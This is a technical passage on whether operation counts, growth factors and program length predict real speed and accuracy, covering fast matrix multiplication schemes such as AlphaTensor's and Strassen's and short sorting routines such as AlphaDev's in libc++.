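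Both schemes use 48 products, but Dumas and colleagues count 284 additions and scalings per level for the new one, against 230 for the earlier one. This raises the leading constant in the total operation count from about 8.19 to 9.88. The comparison depends on how well each program is optimized. In the paper that introduced the earlier scheme, Dumas and colleagues give a program for it with 315 operations, more than the accurate new scheme needs. For very large matrices the difference disappears, because another way of organizing the additions reduces the constant to 7 for both schemes.

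### Accuracy measures are proxies too

A growth factor is itself a stand-in for the errors that users will see, and there are several growth factors to choose from. Strassen's 12 comes from describing each input matrix by its largest entry. One can describe it instead by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which mathematicians call the 2-norm. The size of each factor in the table then follows the same rule, so a₁₁ + a₂₂ counts as √2 instead of 2. Strassen's first entry now gives

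2 + √2 + √2 + 2 ≈ 6.83.

Dumas and colleagues compare five schemes in both ways. They also give the exponent of N in the error bound under full recursion, which puts 2×2 and 4×4 schemes on the same scale. In both cases the bound is on the largest error in the output.

| Scheme | Products | Growth factor, inputs measured by largest entry | Power of N | Growth factor, inputs measured by 2-norm | Power of N |
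|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 2×2 | 7 | 18 | 4.170 | 8 | 3.000 |
| Strassen, 2×2 | 7 | 12 | 3.585 | 6.83 | 2.772 |
| Accurate 2×2 (2024) | 7 | 17.48 | 4.128 | 5.97 | 2.577 |
| First rational 4×4 | 48 | 288 | 4.085 | 38.16 | 2.628 |
| Accurate 4×4 (2026) | 48 | 148 | 3.605 | 25.46 | 2.335 |

Strassen's scheme ranks first by the older measure, which most of the literature uses, and fourth by the 2-norm measure. Dumas and colleagues then multiplied random matrices with normally distributed entries and recorded the largest error in each result. Ranking the schemes by these errors gave the same order as the 2-norm measure. A designer who chose by the older measure would therefore have picked Strassen's scheme and got larger errors in these tests.

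Sidebottom's measurements on an Apple M4 Pro suggest that even the 2-norm growth factor is not quite the right thing to minimize. The member of the 48-product scheme's family with the lowest growth factor that Sidebottom reports, 21.4, had no less error than the 2026 scheme, whose growth factor is 25.5. Another member, with a growth factor of about 22.6, had roughly a quarter less error than either.

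A growth factor adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign. Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians combine them by adding their squares. Sidebottom therefore uses what he calls an amplification ratio, which for Strassen's scheme is √(4 + 2 + 2 + 4) / √(1 + 1) ≈ 2.45. Among the members of the 48-product family that he compares, the one with about a quarter less error also has the lowest amplification ratio.

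The amplification ratio can also vary widely within a family. A scheme by A. V. Smirnov multiplies a 3×3 matrix by a 3×6 matrix with 40 products instead of 54. Its published coefficients have a ratio of 10.8, while the accurate member of the same family has a ratio of 2.36.

This measure also applies only in some cases. Sidebottom replaced a version of the 40-product scheme that had a ratio of 2.55 with one that had a ratio of 2.28. When the program used the new version as the upper of two levels, the error fell by 3% to 17%. When it was the only level, the error was no lower and sometimes 15% higher, because the change of coordinates added rounding errors and there was no lower level whose errors it could reduce.

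Fast schemes don't always lose accuracy in practice. The amplification ratio alone implies that one level of the 48-product scheme should produce 1.41 times the error of the ordinary method, but Sidebottom measured 0.74 times the error of Apple's multiplication routine. He attributes this to the smaller blocks, whose shorter sums collect less rounding error, and to the averaging over many products in each output, which dilutes the occasional large error. His best combinations of accurate schemes had between 0.38 and 0.61 times the error of Apple's routine on matrices with 3,456 to 13,824 rows. For these inputs, at least, minimizing the product count and then choosing good coefficients gave the designers both the speed and the accuracy they wanted.

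### Badly scaled inputs

Those matrices had random entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, which is the favourable case for fast schemes. These schemes add entries from different rows and columns, and they lose accuracy when the entries have very different sizes.

Suppose a computer that keeps four significant digits multiplies two 2×2 matrices, A and B, to get C. Both have ones on the diagonal and entries around 0.0001 elsewhere, with a₁₂ = 0.0001111 and b₁₂ = 0.0001234. The school method gives c₁₂ = 0.0001234 + 0.0001111 = 0.0002345, which is exact. Strassen's scheme computes m₃ = 0.0001234 − 1, which rounds to −0.9999, and m₅ = 1 + 0.0001111, which rounds to 1.000. It then adds them to get c₁₂ = 0.0001, less than half the correct value.

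The error is about 0.00013. This is an excellent result relative to the largest entry of the product, which is about 1, since a single rounding to four digits can cause a relative error of 0.0005. But the error is so large relative to the entry itself that the computed value is useless.

Sidebottom reports both kinds of error for larger matrices. The maximum error is the largest error in any entry, divided by the largest entry of the exact answer. The entrywise error is the largest ratio of any entry's error to the combined size of the terms that make up that entry. The table gives his single-precision results for matrices with 6,912 rows.

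| Inputs | Error measure | Apple's routine | Fast schemes | Fast schemes after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly sized entries | Maximum | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Entrywise | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Rows of A and columns of B shrink a millionfold | Maximum | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Entrywise | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 601 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Columns of A grow a millionfold, rows of B shrink to match | Maximum | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.065 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
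| | Entrywise | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0064 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Off-diagonal blocks a million times smaller | Maximum | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | Entrywise | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.10 | 0.12 |

When the rows of A and the columns of B shrink, maximum error alone is a misleading measure of the fast schemes' accuracy. Their maximum error is a tenth of that of Apple's routine, but their entrywise error is 601, and the smallest entries of the answer have no correct digits. In double precision, the same entries have about six correct digits.

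The third kind of input is less misleading because the failure shows up in both measures. Each factor applied to a column of A cancels against the inverse factor on the matching row of B, so the true product does not change. But a fast scheme adds columns of very different sizes before the factors cancel, and the small ones lose their digits to rounding.

### Repairing the scale, and where that fails

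Ballard and colleagues proposed rescaling the matrices before multiplying them and undoing the scaling afterwards. Sidebottom rescales by powers of two, which change only the exponent of a binary floating-point number and so cause no rounding. The program first multiplies each row of A and each column of B by a power of two that brings its largest entry close to 1. It then balances each column of A against the corresponding row of B by multiplying one by a power of two and dividing the other by the same number. Finally, it runs the fast scheme and divides the row and column factors out of the result.

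This completely fixes the problem for the second and third kinds of input. After rescaling, the errors of Sidebottom's default programs were between 0.44 and 1.15 times those of Apple's routine by both measures, on every kind of input he tried except one. Rescaling adds at most about 4% to the running time. It also slightly increases the error on well-scaled single-precision inputs, because a few matrix rows happen to get a different power of two from their neighbours, which introduces a small mismatch in scale. In the first row of the table, the maximum error rises from 0.57 to 0.78 times that of Apple's routine. Sidebottom points out that the program could skip rescaling when the entries are already similar in size, but his library doesn't do this yet, and it doesn't rescale by default.

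The exception is the last kind of input in the table, which has the same pattern as the 2×2 example. Rescaling rows and columns cannot fix it. Multiplying the rows of A by r₁ and r₂ and its columns by t₁ and t₂ multiplies both a₁₁a₂₂ and a₁₂a₂₁ by r₁r₂t₁t₂, so the ratio between the two products never changes. If the diagonal entries start out ten thousand times larger than the others, no choice of factors can make all four similar. One would have to split the matrices into blocks and multiply those separately.

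Better coefficients would not restore the school method's entrywise error guarantee. Ballard and colleagues cite a theorem that any method with this guarantee must perform at least N³ arithmetic operations, and even one level of a fast scheme gives it up. The inaccuracy of AlphaTensor's worst schemes could have been avoided without adding multiplications, but the loss of the entrywise guarantee is a consequence of using fewer of them.

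IBM leaves this decision to the user. Its ESSL library has long offered Winograd's variant of Strassen's scheme as a separate routine alongside the ordinary one. Sidebottom notes that the routine comes with a warning that it can be inaccurate when the inputs differ widely in scale.

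## Matrix multiplication: fewer multiplications and actual running time

A fast matrix multiplication scheme can use fewer multiplications without running faster. IBM's ESSL doesn't run on Apple computers, so Sidebottom programmed ESSL's published algorithm, up to four levels of Winograd's variant, on top of Apple's multiplication routine. The table gives his times from two runs on an Apple M4 Pro for single-precision matrices with 13,824 rows.

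| Levels of Winograd's variant | Multiplications left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (Apple's routine) | 100% | 1.55 s |
| 1 | 87.5% | 1.45 s |
| 2 | 76.6% | 1.37 s |
| 3 | 67.0% | 1.39 s |
| 4 | 58.6% | 2.24 s |

The third level removes another eighth of the multiplications but doesn't make the program any faster. With four levels, the program does 41% fewer multiplications than Apple's routine but takes over 40% longer.

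### Why saved products are not saved time

The additions in a fast scheme act on whole blocks, and large blocks don't fit in a processor's small, fast caches. If a program splits a double-precision matrix with 13,824 rows into a 4×4 grid, each block takes 95 megabytes. To add two blocks, the processor has to read both from main memory and write the sum back, which takes much longer than the arithmetic.

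A program can avoid most of this traffic by fusing the additions into a single pass. For each position within a block, it loads the 16 entries of A at that position, computes all 48 combinations the scheme needs, and writes them out. It reads each input block once and writes each output block once, regardless of the number of additions. One version of the 48-product scheme has 262 additions and scalings. Doing these one at a time could take 786 block transfers by Sidebottom's count, while three fused passes need 192.

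With fused passes, the time to multiply two n×n matrices using a g×g grid and R products is roughly

T(n) = R × T(n/g) + (3 + 3R/g²) × n² × w/B,

where w is the number of bytes per matrix entry and B is the speed of the memory in bytes per second. The first term is the time for the R smaller products. The second is the memory traffic: one pass reads A and writes R blocks, another does the same for B, and a third reads the R products and writes C. For the 48-product scheme the bracket comes to 12. The number of additions doesn't appear in the formula.

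This model explains why fast schemes need large matrices. At 13,824 rows in single precision, one level of the 48-product scheme removes a quarter of the multiplications, which saves about 0.39 of Apple's 1.55 seconds, and Sidebottom measured about 0.07 seconds for the passes. Halving the number of rows divides the saving by eight but the time for the passes only by four. At 1,728 rows, if the machine ran at the same rates, the level would save 0.0008 seconds of multiplication and add 0.0011 seconds of passes. The break-even point by this arithmetic is about 2,500 rows. In practice, Sidebottom found that no fast scheme saved time below about 3,000 rows in single precision, or 1,728 in double precision.

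Small blocks also slow down the library routine. In single precision, Apple's routine performs 3.2 to 3.3 trillion operations per second on matrices with 2,048 rows or more, but only 2.6 trillion at 512 rows. A 4×4 level that turns a product of size 2,048 into 48 products of size 512 therefore does 25% less arithmetic, but at a rate about 20% lower. This reduces running time by about 6%, before counting the time taken by the passes.

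Each further level of recursion adds more memory traffic than the one above it. The 48-product scheme turns the 16 blocks of A into 48 combinations, so the next level has three times as much data to read and write. Libraries that use fast schemes therefore apply one to three levels and compute the remaining smaller products with the ordinary routine.

### Rewarding measured speed

Fawzi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which AlphaTensor's reward included running time. The program still lost a point for every product. When it reached a correct scheme, a server with the target chip ran the scheme, and the program received a bonus of

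5 × (time of two-level Strassen / time of the new scheme − 0.8).

Raising that ratio by 0.2 counted as much as saving one product. The designers wanted both faster schemes and fewer products, and they had to choose the number 5 themselves to weigh one against the other. They added the bonus only late in training, after AlphaTensor had learned to find schemes with few products. They reasoned that rewarding running time alone might be enough in theory, but that the product count helped steer the learning towards efficient schemes.

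The team ran separate searches for schemes that were fast on an Nvidia V100 graphics chip and on a TPU v2, a Google chip designed for machine learning. Each search timed schemes on multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows. The scheme was applied once, to matrices split into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and the standard routine multiplied the blocks of size 2,048. The table shows how much faster each scheme was than the chip's standard multiplication routine, including on sizes that the search never timed.

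| Rows | V100: two-level Strassen | V100: AlphaTensor | TPU: two-level Strassen | TPU: AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 10,240 | 6.8% | 10.7% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 14,336 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 18,432 | 15.3% | 17.9% | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

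All these schemes use 49 products instead of 64. If time depended only on products, every entry would be a speedup of about 31%. AlphaTensor's schemes need more additions than two-level Strassen, so they would rank below it on operation counts. They run faster because the compiler can fuse their additions into fewer, larger operations.

The gains depend on the chip and the matrix size. The scheme tailored to the V100 was 8.5% faster than the standard routine on that chip but only 2.8% faster on the TPU, where plain two-level Strassen was 6.6% faster. The scheme tailored to the TPU was 10.3% faster on the TPU but only 4.4% faster on the V100, about the same as Strassen. Among schemes tuned on the TPU, the one for matrices with 16,384 rows was 13.5% faster at that size, compared with 11.2% for the one tuned for 8,192 rows, but it was the slower of the two at 8,192.

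Running time is also noisier to measure than the product count, which is exact. When the team timed one scheme repeatedly with a simple benchmark, its estimated lead over Strassen ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the graphics chip changes its clock speed as it runs. The team therefore alternated timings of Strassen with timings of each candidate, and tested the most promising schemes on up to 17 servers. The timings also left out splitting the matrices into blocks, because a hand-written program could do that in almost no time.

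On the BLIS mailing list, Brown pointed out that AlphaTensor's schemes beat Strassen by only a few percent on the TPU. He recalled that a careful implementation of Strassen's scheme on ordinary processors had gained more than 10% over the standard routine, and he couldn't tell whether the difference came from the hardware or the implementation. AlphaTensor's experiment shows that a search can optimize running time directly, but it is less clear how much of the gain would remain against code that an expert had tuned by hand.

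### Faster and more accurate on one machine

Sidebottom's measurements are more recent and more detailed, but they come from one author and one computer. His program combines different schemes at different levels. It first times the passes and products on the machine, then predicts each combination's running time and picks a fast one that it predicts will be at least as accurate as Apple's routine.

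| Rows | Precision | Apple's routine | Mixed schemes | Speed-up | Error relative to Apple's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,456 | Single | 0.0244 s | 0.0204 s | 1.20× | 0.42 |
| 6,912 | Single | 0.194 s | 0.137 s | 1.41× | 0.57 |
| 13,824 | Single | 1.551 s | 0.907 s | 1.71× | 0.38 |
| 3,456 | Double | 0.0974 s | 0.0715 s | 1.36× | 0.58 |
| 6,912 | Double | 0.765 s | 0.445 s | 1.72× | 0.61 |
| 13,824 | Double | 6.138 s | 3.265 s | 1.88× | 0.50 |

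These errors, too, are for evenly scaled random inputs.

Fewer products account for only part of these speed-ups. At 13,824 rows the program uses the accurate 40-product version of Smirnov's scheme at both levels, which leaves (40/54)², or 55%, of the multiplications. That reduction alone could make the program at most 1.82 times as fast, but Sidebottom measured 1.88 in double precision. The rest comes from scheduling. Apple's routine keeps only two or three processor cores busy, so Sidebottom runs several products at once and prepares the next blocks on the idle cores. With the same products and additions, one two-level combination in single precision took 1.171 seconds when it called Apple's routine for one product at a time and 0.918 seconds with this scheduling.

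Such effects obscure small differences in product count, and going from 49 products to 48 made no clear difference to speed on this machine. One level of the 48-product scheme does 2% fewer multiplications than two levels of Strassen's, which use 49 products. At 13,824 rows, the 48-product scheme was 5% faster in single precision (1.282 seconds against 1.353) and 1% slower in double precision (5.026 against 4.971).

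A scheme that saves more products per level can still be a poor choice. One scheme for 6×6 grids needs 153 products instead of 216, or 71% as many, compared with 75% for the 48-product scheme. But each of its passes reads and writes 189 blocks at once. On the M4 Pro, passes slow down beyond about 64 blocks, and the passes of a 5×5 scheme with 118 blocks ran at half the memory speed. Sidebottom ruled out the larger schemes for this reason and because their published versions amplify rounding errors more.

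### When fewer additions don't help

Researchers also compete to reduce the number of additions. Sidebottom compared three programs for the 48-product scheme, with 201, 284 and 315 additions and scalings, and their total running times were within 1% of each other. Details that operation counts leave out mattered far more. Getting the compiler to produce code that processes several entries at once made the passes 4.3 times as fast, and shifting the blocks slightly in memory, so that they no longer occupied the same part of the cache, gave another factor of 2.5.

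He then tested a scheme that multiplies matrices of the same shape using 42 products instead of 40. Its additions take less computation because its coefficients are only −1, 0 and 1. The table compares the two schemes at 13,824 rows in single precision.

| | 40 products | 42 products |
|---|---|---|
| Additions, scalings and sign changes per level | 353 to 383 | 139 to 154 |
| Time for the passes of one level | 0.056 s | 0.056 s |
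| Total time, one level | 1.221 s | 1.292 s |
| Total time, two levels | 0.902 s | 0.987 s |
| Largest relative error, two levels | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Cutting the additions by more than half saved no time. The 42-product scheme's two extra products should make it 5% slower at one level and about 10% slower at two, and it was 9% to 11% slower across all his tests with two such levels. It was also less accurate.

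The product count therefore predicted the result of this comparison well, and addition counts predicted little on this machine. This is good evidence for the product count as an objective, but the two schemes have the same shape and move nearly the same amount of data, and Sidebottom had already engineered the passes to run at memory speed. He concludes that people searching for schemes to use in programs like his should minimize products first and error amplification second, and ignore additions.

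Additions can still affect running time if a program handles them badly. When Sidebottom wrote out the sums of the 40-product scheme without reusing intermediate results, one pass needed 18 operations per output and arithmetic became the bottleneck. Shortening the programs sped up the passes by a quarter and the whole multiplication by 1% to 7%. A program that makes a separate trip through memory for every addition would presumably gain more from shortening, but he didn't build one for the larger schemes.

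### Cheaper programs still to be timed

The number of additions has kept falling. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for the 48-product scheme with 204 additions and scalings, down from 315 in the first program. With full recursion, this lowers the leading constant in the total operation count from 10.84 to 1 + 204/32 = 7.375.

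They reduce the constant further, to 5.667, by changing how the program stores the matrices. The program converts A and B into a larger set of combinations once at the start, runs the whole recursion in that form, and converts the result back at the end. The recursion takes less work, but the conversions add some. Their formulas give the following numbers of additions and scalings, counted in operations on the smallest blocks.

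| Levels | First program | New program | New program with conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 315 | 204 | 237 |
| 2 | 20,160 | 13,056 | 13,312 |
| 3 | 1,048,320 | 678,912 | 621,440 |

The version with the best leading constant needs more additions than the plain new program at one or two levels of recursion. It needs fewer only at the third level, and many libraries stop recursing before then. The leading constant describes the operation count for very large matrices, so it is a proxy for the operation count at practical depths as well as for running time.

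Dumas and colleagues claim no measured improvement in running time and leave numerical experiments to future work. Sidebottom's result for the 201-operation program suggests that the saving will be hard to detect wherever fused passes already run at memory speed. Sidebottom also cites measurements by the same five authors on two x86 processors, in exact arithmetic. One, two and three levels of the 48-product scheme ran within a few percent of two, four and six levels of Winograd's variant. Those tests compare 48 products with 49. Timing the 204-operation program against the 315-operation one, with and without fused passes, would show whether using fewer additions saves any time.

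## Sorting routines: program length, latency and the sizes of array tested

A routine that sorts three or five numbers is so short that a search can build it one processor instruction at a time. Counting its instructions is easy and exact, while measuring its latency, the time it takes to finish on a given machine, requires many runs. Length is therefore a convenient proxy for latency, and it works well for some kinds of program but not others. Even a real reduction in latency can make little difference once the routine is part of a larger sort.

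### Superoptimization

A compiler improves a program through many small local changes, while a superoptimizer searches for the best program that computes the same function, even if it looks nothing like the original. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a search that generates every sequence of instructions from a chosen set, shortest first, until one matches the original's function. For the function that returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number, a compiler produced nine instructions and the search found a program of four.

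Massalin guaranteed only that the results were optimal "in space", though they were usually fast as well. One example, a program for absolute values, is longer than the usual method but contains no jumps to other parts of the code. Massalin noted that it might be the faster of the two on processors where jumps are slow.

STOKE, the system described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that improve its score. The score combines errors in the output with an estimate of running time. The estimate adds up the average latency of each instruction, because compiling and timing every candidate would have been far too slow. It tracked real running times well, except for programs in which the processor could execute unusually many or few instructions at once. STOKE therefore times every final candidate whose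 score is within 20% of the best and returns the fastest. For a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL, it found code 1.6 times as fast as the gcc compiler's output with full optimization.

### AlphaDev's game

AlphaDev is a Google DeepMind system that plays a single-player game much like AlphaTensor's. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), each move adds one assembly instruction to a program. An instruction might copy a value into a register (one of the processor's few internal storage slots), compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way (a conditional move). The reward has one part for correct outputs and one for speed, for which the designers either penalized each instruction or used measured latency.

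A program that only compares and copies numbers responds to their order, not their size, so a finite set of tests covers every input. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways if ties count, and six numbers in 4,683. For sorts of six or more items, Mankowitz and colleagues proved that sequences of zeros and ones are enough, which reduces the six-item tests to 64. These tests are therefore an exact check for sorts of a fixed size. Some of AlphaDev's other problems had no exact check. For VarInt, a routine that decodes numbers in Google's Protocol Buffers format, the team used 80 inputs that cover common cases.

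To measure latency, a timing service ran each selected program on 10,000 random inputs and collected 1,000 such measurements across ten machines. The team used the fifth percentile of these measurements, assuming that most disturbances can only slow a program down. AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated and used a neural network's predictions for the rest.

### How AlphaDev saved an instruction

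The best human programs for fixed sizes implement sorting networks, which are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps. Each step puts the smaller of two values first. On these processors, a step needs four instructions: one to copy a value into a spare register, one to compare, and two conditional moves. A program for n items must also read n values from memory and write n back. A network with c steps therefore takes 4c + 2n instructions, which gives 18 for three items, 28 for four and 46 for five. AlphaDev's programs had 17, 28 and 42 instructions respectively.

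The saving for three items comes from omitting an unnecessary copy. With values A, B and C, the network first sorts B and C, so that B ≤ C. It then compares A with C and keeps the smaller, min(A, C), in first place. The last step compares min(A, C) with B, and would normally begin by copying min(A, C) into a spare register in case it is the smallest of the three. If min(A, C) is less than B, it is also less than C, so it must be A, which a register still holds from the step before. If min(A, C) is not less than B, the program would overwrite the copy with B anyway.

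Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024), in *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, showed that AlphaDev's savings follow this general pattern, and automated the search for such copies in networks of up to 128 items. Their program is two instructions shorter than AlphaDev's for seven items and one longer for five. The shorter programs need more registers. They expect the savings to add up to a significant reduction in running time and energy, but they timed only their optimizer and not the sorts it produced.

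### Where length predicts latency

Mankowitz and colleagues tested program length as a proxy for latency by generating correct sorting programs of different lengths, timing them, and computing the correlation between length and latency. A correlation of 1 means latency rises with length in a perfect straight line, 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative value means longer programs tend to be faster.

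| Routine | Correlation of length with latency |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3 items | 1.00 |
| Exactly 4 items | 1.00 |
| Exactly 5 items | 0.98 |
| Exactly 6 items | 0.99 |
| Exactly 7 items | 0.98 |
| Up to 3 items | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 items | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 items | −0.68 |

The fixed-size programs have no branches, which are points where execution can take different paths, so the processor executes every instruction every time. A routine for up to five items has to check how many there are and jump to the right code, so no single input uses all of the instructions. A longer routine can then be faster, because the extra instructions can give some inputs a shorter path.

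For these variable-size routines, the team rewarded measured latency instead. AlphaDev's programs took 4% to 6% less time than the human benchmarks. In a separate programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions to the human program's 13 but took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

The team also adapted STOKE's method for comparison with AlphaDev. Timing candidates during the search was impractical, so the search minimized length and the team timed all the correct programs afterward. When started from a good program, the adapted method matched AlphaDev on fixed sizes of three to five items, but AlphaDev found faster programs for variable sizes. Timing programs after the search helps only if the proxy, length, has led the search to some fast ones, though AlphaDev's different search method may also account for part of its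 lead.

For fixed sizes, program length and latency were almost perfectly correlated. The three-item programs in that test ranged from about 18 to 22 instructions, so the result shows that several unnecessary instructions slow a program down. It does not show that removing one particular instruction helps, or that programs of equal length are equally fast.

### From five items to 262,144

The team translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five items into C++ and contributed them to libc++, the C++ standard library of the LLVM compiler project. For five items, they chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because it led to more efficient C++.

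They then ran the library's own microbenchmarks, which time one small routine by running it repeatedly in isolation. The suite also times the library's full sort, which calls the small routines many times. The table gives the results in nanoseconds on an Intel Skylake processor. These must be times per item, since no processor could sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds.

| Items | 32-bit integers: old | New | Change | Floats: old | New | Change |
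|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.86 | 2.18 | −55.2% | 5.28 | 2.07 | −60.7% |
| 4 | 5.43 | 1.96 | −63.9% | 5.88 | 1.81 | −69.2% |
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | −70.9% | 7.22 | 2.09 | −71.1% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | −9.1% | 11.0 | 11.3 | +2.1% |
| 64 | 18.4 | 17.4 | −5.7% | 19.8 | 19.8 | not significant |
| 256 | 25.8 | 24.7 | −4.1% | 27.9 | 28.0 | +0.4% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | −2.8% | 36.0 | 36.2 | +0.5% |
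| 16,384 | 47.2 | 46.3 | −1.9% | 52.1 | 52.3 | +0.5% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | −1.0% | 67.6 | 68.4 | +1.2% |

Removing one instruction cannot explain gains of 50% to 70%. AlphaDev's four-item program is as long as the human sorting network, yet the library's four-item routine became more than twice as fast. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the saved instruction and partly to branchless code, but no instruction was saved at four items, so only the second reason can apply there.

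Human researchers already knew the value of removing branches. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) studied sorting networks as the base case of Quicksort, the part that handles small pieces of the array. Counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage, so a designer who relied on those counts would have rejected a good idea. But real programs ran significantly faster, because processors can execute several steps of a network at once and conditional moves avoid branches.

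For integers, most of the decline in the table is simple dilution. The new routines save 4.8 nanoseconds per item at five items but only about 1 nanosecond at 16, where other code does much of the work. From there to 16,384 items, the saving stays close to 1 nanosecond. Meanwhile, the total time per item grows by about 3.6 nanoseconds whenever the array doubles in size, because the sort has to split it more times. For an array of n items, the old time per item is roughly

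10.5 + 3.6 × (log₂ n − 4) nanoseconds.

A fixed saving of 1 nanosecond would be 9.5% of this at 16 items, 3.1% at 1,024 and 1.6% at 262,144. The measured gains are 9.1%, 2.8% and 1.0%.

Dilution cannot explain the loss for floats, the format for numbers with fractional parts, because it can shrink a gain towards zero but cannot turn it into a loss. The new routines must either take longer when the full sort calls them or slow down the code around them, and the team gives no explanation. The loss did not occur on the other two processors tested.

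| Processor | Type of number | Change at 5 items | Change at 262,144 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integer | −70.9% | −1.0% |
| | 64-bit integer | −71.0% | −1.3% |
| | Float | −71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integer | −61.0% | −1.7% |
| | 64-bit integer | −59.1% | −0.5% |
| | Float | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integer | −69.7% | not significant |
| | 64-bit integer | −73.7% | −2.8% |
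| | Float | −78.6% | −0.8% |

The five-item microbenchmark does little to predict which large sorts will gain most. On Skylake its three results are almost identical, but the large sorts range from 1.3% faster to 1.2% slower. Mankowitz and colleagues summarize the improvements as up to 70% for five items and roughly 1.7% for more than 250,000, but the average across the nine large sorts is closer to 1%. That may still be worthwhile for a library that runs as often as this one, and measuring the large sorts was the right way to establish the size of the gain.

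### Shorter programs and faster programs

Within days of publication, the programmer zeux (2023) tested whether removing the copy instruction makes the code faster. He wrote out the last two steps of the three-item network and ran them a billion times on an AMD Ryzen 7 5900X, with and without the instruction. Both versions took the same number of processor cycles.

Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, explain that a copy between registers takes so little time because a modern processor changes which physical register a name refers to instead of moving the value. The instruction still takes up cache space and decoding capacity, so removing it could help where those are scarce. A commenter on Stack Exchange (2023) suggested that removing it might also shorten the longest chain of instructions that must wait for one another. The test by zeux found neither benefit, but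 it covers only one processor.

Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, disputed both the length record and the speed. Mankowitz and colleagues had reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three items, a computation that took more than three days. Neri wrote a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that has no branches but looks up the final positions in a small table. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum if a program may use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves, so the proof's conclusion holds for those instructions but not for the processor's full set.

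Neri's faster program is an ordinary sorting network written in C++. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but ran between 1.06 and 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's in six tests. The speedup depended heavily on the compiler. On the same Ryzen processor, it was 1.07 with clang and 1.25 with gcc. Some of the speedup may come from how Neri packaged the programs, since a compiler can rearrange C++ to suit the surrounding code but has to leave AlphaDev's hand-inserted assembly as it is.

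### Timing every shortest program

Ullrich and Hack replaced AlphaDev's learned search with a systematic one. It finds a shortest program for sorting three items in about a tenth of a second on a desktop processor. They don't count the instructions that read and write memory, so the shortest length is 11 instead of 17. They found all 5,602 programs of that length and timed every one on random inputs.

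Among programs of the same length, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds to complete the test and the slowest took 10.9, but a search that minimizes length treats them all as equally good. AlphaDev's program took 6.7 milliseconds and ranked 1,494th among all the programs in the comparison. A plain C++ version took 6.6 milliseconds, although it compiles to one more instruction than AlphaDev's.

Length counts an ordinary move and a conditional move equally, even though the ordinary move takes almost no time. The fastest program had six conditional moves, while the slowest had eight and two fewer ordinary moves, so their lengths were the same. For four items, there were over two million shortest programs, and Ullrich and Hack used a better proxy to decide which to time. They gave moves a weight of 1, comparisons 2 and conditional moves 4, and also considered the longest chain of dependent instructions.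 They then timed 4,000 programs with good scores. The fastest took 9.4 milliseconds, compared with 10.4 for AlphaDev's.

Changing which instructions a program used mattered more than shortening it. Processors also have instructions that directly compute the smaller or larger of two values. With these, Ullrich and Hack's three-item program took 4.57 milliseconds, faster than any of the 5,602 programs. For four items, their program and an ordinary sorting network both had 15 instructions of this kind, but theirs took 7.00 milliseconds and the network took 8.12. They attribute the new programs' speed to fewer instructions having to wait for earlier results.

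### The same routines inside a full sort

Ullrich and Hack also put each three-item routine inside quicksort and mergesort and used them to sort random lists of up to 20,000 items. The table shows total times, with each routine's rank among more than 5,600 routines in brackets. For routines with several versions, they list whichever version did best in each test. The vector-shuffle routine comes from *Faster sorting beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev*, a reply to AlphaDev by the company mimicry. It works out where each item belongs, then moves all the items at once.

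| Three-item routine | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 ms (1) | 759 ms (1) | 1,223 ms (2) |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms (1,494) | 787 ms (1,129) | 1,297 ms (2,113) |
| Neri | 7.1 ms (4,483) | 776 ms (546) | 1,220 ms (1) |
| Vector shuffle | 8.0 ms (5,569) | 782 ms (845) | 1,327 ms (4,202) |
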